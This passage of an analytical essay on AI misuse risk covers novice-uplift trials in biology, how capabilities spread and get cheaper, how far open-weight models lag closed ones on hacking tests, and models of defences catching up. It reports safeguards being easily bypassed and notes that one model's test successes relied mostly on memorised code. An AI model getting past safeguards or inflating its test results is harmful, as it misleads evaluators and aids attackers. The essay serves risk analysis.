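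A model's high test score does not mean that a novice can use the model effectively. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* by giving 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading models from 2025, while others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the others (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four task sets that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

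The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices did not get all the help the models could give. Practice might close some of that gap. Safeguards were not much of an obstacle, as 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm.

Planning a project is closer to the real task than answering questions, but trials of planning have been small. Zhang and colleagues mention that Anthropic found notable uplift in its own trials of planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and that this contributed to stricter safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out, from their tests, that their models would meaningfully help novices.

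Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus, using either the company's new model, Beam, or an existing Chinese model, Kimi K3. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. If Beam helped no more than Kimi K3, releasing Beam might add little risk, even if both models helped a great deal.

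### AI help at the bench

The best evidence on physical work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked without a teacher on five tasks that imitate the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters off, while the rest had only the internet.

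Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, with the clearest lead in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. The AI group also got further through the procedures on average. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

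The trial does not show that AI made no difference, because so few people succeeded in either group that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected about 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. The results do make a fourfold improvement like the one on written questions look unlikely, at least for novices using the models of that time. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, and the AI group found AI less helpful as the weeks went by.

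The study also provides some evidence against the tacit-knowledge argument, apart from its findings about AI. Five people with no teacher and no AI learned the core tasks in eight weeks. More than half of the internet group grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. However, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not need to hide their work. They also did not have to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project, and the hardest tasks were simpler than their real counterparts.

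In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations. They found that AI helped so much less at the bench partly because participants used the wrong materials or methods, not only because text cannot teach manual skill. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them. The original data suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly and only 12 of them had then succeeded, which pointed to poor manual skill. But the notebooks showed that just 29 had used the right pieces and the right method. Up to 41% of those 29 succeeded, about twice the apparent rate.

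Many of the others had followed bad advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. Their analysis covers one task, and some of those who chose wrongly might have failed in the lab anyway. But it suggests that the corrected mistakes caused part of the gap between written and physical results, so 1.4 is probably too low for 2026. Other parts of the gap may shrink too. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes AI systems that can plan physical experiments and carry them out with laboratory equipment, which would leave less for a novice to do by hand.

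### Estimating the likelihood of misuse

An analyst has to combine this mixed evidence into a judgement about what people will do. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the work into three stages: plausibility (whether the system can do the harmful task at all), performance (how well it does the task) and observed use (whether people use it for this in practice).

Testers usually check whether a misuse is plausible by playing the attacker before a system's release. One success shows that the misuse is possible, but failures prove less, because a better prompt or an added tool might bring out an ability the testers missed. Goldstein and Sastry therefore suggest adding a safety margin by treating a system that comes close to completing a harmful task as capable of it.

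Performance covers reliability, cost and ease of use, and above all whether the system beats what an attacker already has. In 2023 students used chatbots to get the names of four possible pandemic viruses and instructions for making them. The exercise alarmed policymakers, but nobody had checked whether a search engine would have done as well. The trials with an internet-only group make that comparison. They cannot measure intent, because their participants were volunteers and testing the system on real terrorists would be unethical.

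Evidence of intent comes from observing who misuses a system, for what, and how often. Actual misuse can differ from what analysts expect. In the 1980s American officials feared that public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. Companies can watch for misuse of models that run on their own computers. For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, change and run, investigators depend on leaks, criminal forums and journalism.

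Attackers also hide what they do, so the record is incomplete. Nobody outside Aum noticed its first sprayings, and police who collected samples of its anthrax did not test them until after the subway attack. If other groups have also failed unnoticed, attempts are more common and less likely to succeed than the record suggests.

Goldstein and Sastry's stages fit the three factors of the hazard rate, though they offer no formula. Performance tests give evidence about the number of holders and the chance that an attempt succeeds, and observed use gives evidence about the rate of attempts. Suppose an analyst expects one serious biological attempt every twenty years and gives each a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk over fifty years is then 4.9%. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, the risk rises to 6.8%. If AI makes it 2.6 times as likely, which is near the top of the range from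 the bench trial, the risk rises to about 12%. These ratios describe a single laboratory task, but an attack involves many steps, so even modest help with each could multiply into a larger effect.

The calculation also assumes a fixed number of attempts, which is its weakest assumption. Difficulty has probably put off many people who would otherwise have tried. Aum turned to sarin after its biological weapons failed, and a group with better advice might have kept working on biological weapons.

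## How quickly a capability spreads from its first holders

Technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve. The number of holders grows slowly at first, then faster as people learn from those who already have the technology, and then slowly again once most of those who will ever get it have it. The 5% annual growth in one of the earlier examples could not continue forever, because the number of holders would eventually exceed the number of people alive.

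### The S-shaped curve

The marketing researcher Frank Bass published the best-known equation for such a curve in 1969, to forecast sales of goods such as colour televisions:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The ceiling M is the number of people who will ever have the capability, and F is the share of them who already have it, so the number of holders at any time is N = MF. The constant p is the yearly rate of independent adoption, at which people without the capability would get it even if nobody else had it. The term qF represents imitation, which grows with F.

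A state that builds a weapon entirely from its own research is an independent adopter. Published methods, hired experts, stolen designs and sales by existing holders all raise q. News that somebody has succeeded may also raise q, because it shows that the work is possible. Holders who keep their methods secret therefore lower q but not p. When q is much larger than p, growth is fastest when almost half of the eventual holders have the capability. When q is zero, the curve is not S-shaped, and growth is fastest on the first day.

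The long-run risk depends heavily on the ceiling, which is very hard to estimate from early data. Written in terms of N, the equation becomes

dN/dt = pM + (q − p)N − (q/M)N²

While N is far below M, the last term is too small to notice, so the early curve depends only on pM and q − p. Two capabilities with very different ceilings can have the same values of both. For example, pM and q − p are the same for capability A, which has a ceiling of 1,000 holders, p = 0.01 and q = 0.5 a year, and capability B, which has a ceiling of 100,000 holders, p = 0.0001 and q = 0.4901 a year.

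| Years since the start | Holders of A | Holders of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 3 | 66 | 68 |
| 5 | 188 | 216 |
| 10 | 762 | 2,652 |
| 15 | 976 | 24,140 |

To tell A from B after three years, an analyst would have to distinguish 66 holders from 68, and nobody can count the holders of a secret capability that precisely. By year 15, B has 25 times as many holders as A. If each holder has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the hazard rate is then about 0.1% a year for A and 2.4% for B. An analyst can't estimate the ceiling, M, from the growth data until growth starts to slow, when nearly half of the eventual holders already have the capability. Until then, any estimate has to come from other evidence, such as what the capability costs and who can pay for it. M can also rise as the price falls, which Bass's equation doesn't allow for.

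### Why every fixed AI capability gets cheaper

For AI, the cost has fallen quickly and fairly steadily. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model of what follows from this. An actor invests a sum of money, i, in computing power to train a model. The price of hardware determines how many operations the money buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines how well a model trained with that many operations performs. So

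performance = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time. Between 2006 and 2021 the operations available per dollar doubled about every two years, and in image recognition between 2012 and 2022 the operations needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months. Multiplied together, these trends cut the cost of a given performance by a factor of about 3.6 a year. That agrees well with an example in the paper: training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year.

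Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this progress. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that all actors, including the richest, get better performance each year for the same budget.

Their example has three actors: a large investor that tries to advance the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. A model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a threshold, which nobody can reach at first. As efficiency improves, the large investor passes it, then the company, and finally the individual.

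The paper gives no dates, but we can add some by assuming that the large investor has a budget of $100 million, the company $1 million and the individual $10,000, and that costs fall 3.6-fold a year. The company then gets Capability X about 3.6 years after the large investor, and the individual about 7.2 years after the large investor. Each hundredfold cut in budget adds 3.6 years because the wait is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between budgets.

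By the time the individual has Capability X, the large investor's $100 million buys what a trillion dollars would have bought when the investor first reached the threshold. By then, the investor may well have found a Capability Y that nobody else can afford. The leader can therefore stay the same number of years ahead forever, even as each capability spreads to everyone. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, similarly describes the market for open models as "perpetual catch-up" with closed models that keep making new tasks possible.

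Leading companies have also widened the gap by spending more. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. These companies have become less willing to publish their algorithms, which lowers q, the imitation coefficient in Bass's model.

The leader's advantage does little by itself to make Capability X safer. An attacker needs a model that can do the job, and a better model helps the victims only if somebody uses it to protect them. A rich company also won't always be first. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, a specialised program that predicts protein shapes, took about a thousandth of the computing power of GPT-3. A small laboratory might find a dangerous capability in a similarly specialised system before any large company does.

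Some capabilities have a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can gain almost nothing by spending more on them. Once the leader reaches the ceiling, the performance effect stops helping it, but the access effect continues and everyone else catches up. If a dangerous capability has such a ceiling, defenders can no longer count on having a better model than attackers. They might still run many more copies of their model, but otherwise their chances depend on whether the capability favours attack or defence.

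In the model, people can use only the AI systems they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues drop this assumption later in the paper. If the company with $1 million gets Capability X and publishes its AI model's weights, the individual no longer has to wait another 3.6 years. For most people, the relevant delay is then the time until a developer with the capability publishes its weights or somebody steals them.

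### How far open-weight models lag behind

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed models, which users can reach only through their developers, by taking a new open-weight model, finding the first closed model that performed as well, and counting the time between their release dates. The most detailed estimate for hacking comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026. It put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

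The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding flaws in software or breaking encryption. Eighteen were suitable for technical people with little security experience, and eight normally required an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found in its own tests that the two models were about equally good at hacking, but that GLM-5.2's overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

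The seven-month figure comes from "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, had matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks with a five-month lag. On the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when new. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than those from the short tasks, because it has fewer networks to test on.

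Open models were also much cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $850 could make ten runs with Claude or about 700 with DeepSeek. Most of the extra runs would stall early, but tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek both always solved cost $12.50 each with Opus and $0.28 with DeepSeek. A low price per attempt can raise the attempt rate in the hazard formula even when the best available capability stays the same.

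The price of using a model of a given ability has fallen too. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports an estimate by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Processing a million tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) with a model as good as GPT-4 cost about $20 three years ago and now costs about $0.40. The price fell 3.7-fold a year, close to the rate at which training costs fell in the figures Pilz and colleagues used.

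Later in July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights became public. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten.

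The difference was larger on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the best American models scored 76.2%. On average, those American models developed attacks that could run any code an attacker chose for 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 developed no such attacks.

Kimi K3 was much closer to the leaders on general tests than on hacking tests, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests an explanation. An American official had accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for help with hacking, so training on Claude's answers would provide few examples of it. If the accusation is true, Moonshot copied only what Anthropic had let the public see. Moonshot may also have put less effort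 into hacking ability.

The next open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, did much better. Anthropic compared it, after its release in August 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and given only to selected organisations. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be chance. By this test the lag was about four months, but Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued that such models are dangerous, so independent results matter. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) puts GLM-5.3 somewhat further behind, using an index of hacking ability from the research institute Epoch AI.

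Several groups have also measured the lag in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the institute's estimates since 2025. Mozilla based its estimate on the length of tasks that models can complete (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). The researcher Sebastian Raschka compared scores on a single fixed index (summarised in Japanese in Head Topics, *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*).

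| Date of estimate | Ability tested | Lag of the best open models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | General, by length of task | 4.4 months | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware |
| October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Lee and Barry |
| December 2026 | General | 64 days at release | Raschka, in Head Topics |

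These figures show no clear trend. The estimates use different tests, and a single strong release can change the result. Raschka's 64-day lag is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but he found lags of 95 days for Kimi K3 and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo. The date of measurement also matters, because a lag is shortest on the day an open model comes out and then grows until a better one replaces it. By 3 December, the 64 days had become 93.

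Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, calculates that the length of the tasks that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in under a year. That seems doubtful if open models improve partly by learning from closed ones.

### From published weights to actual users

We can use a four-month lag to estimate when the number of holders can start to rise quickly, but not how many people will use the capability, because many people who download the published weights cannot run them. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 AI chips. Mozilla calls such a model open but "not runnable by most who hold it", though anybody with enough money can rent the chips. On the index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server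 scored 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below.

Hardware limits tend to be temporary. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the RSA encryption method in the late 1970s, but ordinary people's computers were too slow to make much use of it until the early 1990s. The delay has been shorter for AI. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year. For someone working at home, the lag may therefore be closer to a year than to four months.

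Many organisations that could run open models don't. In Mozilla's figures, 57% of large enterprises had adopted open models and 73% closed ones. Nobody has a comparable figure for criminals. They have more reason than most users to prefer open models, because a closed model's developer can watch what they do and ban them. Safeguards are another reason. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's tests but never worked on its safeguarded Claude models. When an open model has weak safeguards, its release may be the first time that most people can use the capability. The number of holders could then jump within days, rather than rise gradually as it does in Bass's curve.

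### From test scores to real attacks

Open models may look closer to the leaders on tests than they are in practice. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers could not have seen. The lag may be shorter on public benchmarks because developers train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, or choose methods that do well on them.

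The security company Irregular found a similar problem in GLM-5.3. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined in a bug-finding test. Memorised code does not help with a flaw that nobody has published. In a separate test, the model completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios.

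Simulated networks are easier to attack than real ones. The simulated network The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route for the attacker to find. A model that completes it could probably break into a small, badly protected company, but the result is only weak evidence that it could break into a bank.

Other tests used real software. When a developer fixes a flaw, the corrected code is often public for some time before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for the Firefox browser. It turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. In Anthropic's tests, researchers working with the model also found previously unknown, exploitable flaws. The model can therefore do some real damage, even if its benchmark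 scores exaggerate how often it can do so.

### Whether others can copy a sudden jump

A lag between closed and open models measured during steady progress may not hold after a breakthrough. AISI described the April 2026 improvement in hacking ability, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, as among the largest it had ever seen. It warned that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag did not predict whether open models would match that improvement. In July, the open model Kimi K3 was still well behind the best closed models. In August, GLM-5.3 seems to have matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, about as quickly as open models had matched smaller improvements.

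That is one case, and it may have been easy to reproduce. If a jump in capability comes mostly from more computing power, any developer who can afford the power can repeat it. A new algorithm that one company keeps secret might take others years to rediscover, or a single departing employee could pass it on in an afternoon. The published lags start from a closed model's announcement or release, but its developer had the capability before then, so the true lag is longer by an amount outsiders usually can't measure.

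### Capabilities that need materials or factories

AI models spread this quickly because a copy costs almost nothing. One company pays for the data centre and the training, and anyone who downloads the model avoids both expenses. Plutonium can't be copied, so even a country that has copied a bomb's design needs its own reactor and processing plant, or a supplier willing to take the risk. This is one reason why only nine states have nuclear weapons after eight decades. Factories and purchases are also easier to notice than downloads, so other governments have more time to respond.

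Biological weapons fall somewhere in between. The genetic sequence of a virus is a file that people can copy as easily as a model's weights, but turning it into a virus takes equipment, materials and practical skill. Esvelt estimates that new laboratory techniques take over a decade to reach high-school students, much longer than AI models take to spread.

An attacker who needs both software and laboratory skills has to wait for whichever comes later. Suppose an open model that can plan the work arrives six months after the first closed one, while the laboratory skills take five years to reach the same people. Cutting the model's lag to three months would not let them attack any sooner. But if they could also learn the laboratory skills from the model, and so have them in two years instead of five, they could attack three years sooner.

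## Why risk can peak and then fall as defences catch up

A hacking tool that anyone can download does little harm if software makers have already fixed the flaws it exploits. The hazard rate depends on both the number of holders and the chance that an attempt succeeds. If defences improve fast enough, the hazard rate can peak and then fall while the capability is still spreading.

### A model of the danger window

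The model below is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose the number of holders rises towards a ceiling M:

N(t) = M(1 − e^(−t/D))

D is the time scale of diffusion. After D years, 63% of the eventual holders have the capability. This is Bass's curve without imitation. Suppose also that the chance of success falls as defences improve:

s(t) = e^(−t/A)

A is the time scale of adaptation, which means changes in society that reduce the harm from a capability without limiting who has it. After A years, 37% of the attempts that would have worked at the start still work. If the attempt rate a stays constant, the hazard rate is

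h(t) = aM(1 − e^(−t/D))e^(−t/A)

The hazard starts at zero because nobody has the capability, and it ends near zero because hardly any attempt works. It peaks at t = D ln(1 + A/D). Adding it up over all time gives a total exposure, or cumulative hazard, of

H = aM × A²/(A + D)

Suppose that 1,000 actors eventually hold the capability, that each makes an attempt once in 10,000 years on average, so that aM is 0.1 a year, and that D and A are both five years. The hazard peaks at 2.5% a year after three and a half years, when half of these actors have the capability. After twenty years nearly all of them have it, but the hazard is below 0.2% a year. The cumulative risk is 22%, and 90% of the exposure comes in the first fifteen years.

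| Scenario | D (years) | A (years) | Peak hazard per year | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | 5 | 2.5% | 22% |
| Diffusion four times slower | 20 | 5 | 0.8% | 9.5% |
| Adaptation twice as fast | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5% | 8% |
| Everyone gets the capability at once | 0 | 5 | 10% | 39% |
| Diffusion and adaptation both four times slower | 20 | 20 | 2.5% | 63% |

Halving the adaptation time A reduces the risk slightly more than quadrupling the diffusion time D. Faster adaptation protects against every actor who has the capability, while slower diffusion helps only because defences improve before more actors get it. Slowing diffusion therefore achieves little when adaptation is much slower than diffusion. If A is twenty years, for example, doubling D from five years to ten cuts total exposure by only a sixth. However, the model doesn't account for how hard or expensive each change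 would be, and halving A could be much harder than quadrupling D.

The last row shows that the risk depends heavily on what drives adaptation. The model assumes that defences start improving when the first holder gets the capability, even if nobody has attacked. In practice, people often fix a weakness only after someone has exploited it. If defenders learned only from attacks, slowing diffusion fourfold might slow adaptation fourfold too, and the risk would rise to 63% instead of falling to 9.5%.

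Defenders can also start preparing before the capability begins to spread. If they have L years to do so, an attack's chance of success has already fallen to e^(−L/A) when the spread begins, and total exposure shrinks by the same factor. A head start of six months cuts exposure by 10% if A is five years and by 63% if A is six months. It therefore helps a browser maker that can send out a fix within days far more than it helps a hospital that replaces its equipment once a decade.

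### When defences never stop everything

In the model, the chance of success eventually falls to zero, but real defences usually leave a residual hazard, the hazard rate that remains when they are at their most effective. If 1% of attempts always get through, the residual hazard with the baseline numbers is 0.001 a year, and the cumulative risk is 25% over fifty years, 29% over a century and 71% over a thousand years. If 10% always get through, the cumulative risk is 49% over fifty years and 69% over a century.

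Any constant residual hazard, however small, drives cumulative risk towards certainty. How much this matters depends on the length of the period considered. At 1%, the residual hazard takes about 250 years to add as much exposure as the danger window did, while at 10% it takes less than 30 years.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the gap between the most advanced AI models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

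Toner, a researcher on AI policy, was responding to a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from malicious actors by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. She thinks such measures can achieve what she calls frontier targets, such as limiting who can build the largest computing clusters. She doubts that they can keep a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, from malicious actors for long, because the cost of any such capability keeps falling.

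She compares this to a world where building a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year. At first, inspectors would only have to watch large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually, they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective.

Toner suggests using the buffer to help companies that run critical infrastructure rework their security, to build new AI capabilities into defensive software, and to prepare for pandemics with better monitoring, vaccines and protective equipment. She says she is no expert in either field and offers these only as examples. Many of these measures don't involve AI, so they don't depend on defenders having a better model than attackers.

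Toner proposes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay when a capability becomes widely available, and researchers can get better at forecasting capabilities, so that the buffer starts before any model has them and people can prepare sooner. OpenAI, for example, had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. She took this as a sign that the buffer for that danger had already begun.

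The measured lags suggest that the buffer for hacking is short. With a lag of four to seven months, total exposure in the model falls by only 6% to 11% if A is five years, and by about half to two-thirds if A is six months. Even these reductions require defenders to start work on the first day and keep at it.

Toner accepts that the approach could fail. Somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes publicly available models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Several new dangers might also arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. In the model, faster technological progress does no harm if D and A shrink together, so her worry corresponds to the case where D shrinks but A doesn't.

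### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps to help identify possible adaptations: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Society can adapt at any of the last three steps by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the initial harm, or remedying the damage.

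Their example is spear phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent messages tailored to a particular person. Suppose criminals use AI to write such messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal weapon designs and sell them to a foreign government.

To avoid the attack, the company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and governments can make punishment more likely. To defend against the messages that still arrive, the company can train its staff, install software that flags suspicious emails, and let only a few people open the designs, each needing a colleague's approval. To remedy a theft, it can plant false documents among the real ones beforehand, so that the buyer cannot trust what it has bought. Governments can also make working for the buyer less attractive to people with the relevant tacit knowledge.

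Avoidance lowers the attempt rate, a, and defence lowers the chance of success, s. For repeatable harm, remedies also reduce the damage from each success. Suppose criminals attempt such harm 100 times a year, a tenth of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $50 million, for a yearly loss of $500 million. If avoidance cuts attempts by 30%, defence halves the success rate and remedies cut the damage by 40%, the yearly loss falls by 79% to $105 million, although no single measure would cut it by more than half.

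Action between the initial harm and the final impact can still prevent a terminal catastrophe, though nothing can remedy one afterwards. After somebody releases a dangerous virus, stockpiled masks and fast vaccine production might stop the outbreak from becoming a civilisation-ending pandemic. This would lower s in the hazard formula.

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to adapt. A resilient society repeatedly assesses risks, looks for responses, implements them and measures whether they work. In the model, such a society has a small A. History suggests that A is often large. For example, Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on smoking after the harm was widely known.

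Road traffic is a more encouraging case. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay based on the same framework, describes how road deaths rose during the twentieth century as more people drove, then fell from about 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. It attributes the fall to seatbelts, crumple zones, airbags, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. Risk rises and falls in the same way in the danger window, but the rise in road deaths lasted for most of a century, and societies could learn from each year's accidents, which they could not do after a terminal catastrophe.

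### What happens when both sides invest more

So far, defences have improved steadily. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) give a reason to expect that attackers may gain first. The offence-defence balance is how much harm a given effort by attackers causes against a given effort by defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe ask how it changes when both sides increase their effort in the same proportion.

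One of their models concerns zero-days, software flaws that the maker does not yet know about or has not fixed. Suppose a program has V flaws, and that attackers and defenders each find n of them at random. The chance that defenders have also found any given flaw is n/V, so the expected number known only to the attackers is

n(1 − n/V)

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attackers have 9 zero-days on average. A new AI tool that let each side find 50 would almost triple the attackers' stock, to 25. A better tool that let each side find 90 would bring it back to 9, and if each side found all 100, the attackers would have none.

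Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. Small armies leave gaps in a long front, and an attacker can concentrate its troops at one of them. Suppose the front has ten places to attack, defenders can stop a force up to twice their strength, and at most one unit can usefully fight in one place. When each side has one unit, 0.8 units get through. When each has two, 1.2 get through, and when each has five, none do.

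Garfinkel and Dafoe list conditions that together make risk rise and then fall, though this pattern can also arise without them. The main ones are that defenders who spend enough can cover every possible point of attack, and that a fully covered point is safe. Full cover is probably impossible in missile defence. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, on average 2 missiles out of 10 get through, or 200 out of 1,000. The ship cannot fire an unlimited number of interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens for later work, so the pattern may not apply to biological weapons.

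Even for software, fewer zero-days may not make anyone safe, because an attacker may need only one. If each side has found 99 of 100 flaws, there is still a 99% chance that the attackers know the one the defenders missed. The danger falls sooner if an attack needs several flaws at once. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear plant, used four zero-days.

When AI attackers and defenders were tested against each other, the result depended on how success was measured. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reports that in 23 contests, the defenders patched 54.3% of flaws, while the attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the defenders also had to keep their systems running and prevent every intrusion to count as successful.

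Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that attackers and defenders who use similar automated tools may find the same flaws, which would favour defenders. Their model assumes that no new flaws appear, and that a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as defenders find it. The second assumption is far from true, because the software maker first has to write a fix and its customers have to install it.

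### Intrusions before and after patches

In *Windows of Vulnerability*, Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000) expected intrusions that exploit a software flaw to increase after somebody discovered the flaw and to decline once a patch came out. They then examined the three flaws behind the most incidents reported between 1996 and 1999 to the CERT Coordination Center, which collected reports of computer break-ins.

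The first flaw was in phf, a program that let people search a directory through a website. A user disclosed it in February 1996, and within weeks advisories explained how to fix it. In June somebody released a script that carried out the attack automatically. Reported intrusions increased sharply in August and continued until November 1998.

The second case, in software for reading email, turned out to be two flaws about a year apart, each with its own rise and fall. The third case was a flaw in BIND, which translates internet names into numerical addresses. Its danger window lasted only about six months, perhaps because the people who run such basic infrastructure maintain it more carefully.

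In all three cases, patches were available at least a month before victims reported intrusions. The script, which let people with little skill use the flaw, seems to have started the wave of attacks. In the model's terms, the number of holders jumped while most computers were still unprotected, because few people had installed the patches.

The declines are harder to interpret. Victims chose whether to report, and Arbaugh and colleagues acknowledge that both attackers and administrators lose interest in old flaws. Some of the fall may therefore reflect fewer attempts or fewer reports rather than better protection, and attackers who lost interest could return.

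The declines were also slower than in the model. *A Trend Analysis of Exploitations* (Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues, 2000), by the same researchers and a co-author, fitted a formula to the three cases. The total number of incidents grew roughly with the square root of the time since attacks began. The rate of new incidents therefore fell, but the total would never level off, whereas it does when the chance of success falls exponentially. If the formula held indefinitely, at least one more incident would eventually be almost certain, even with a falling hazard.

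### How fast attackers and defenders move now

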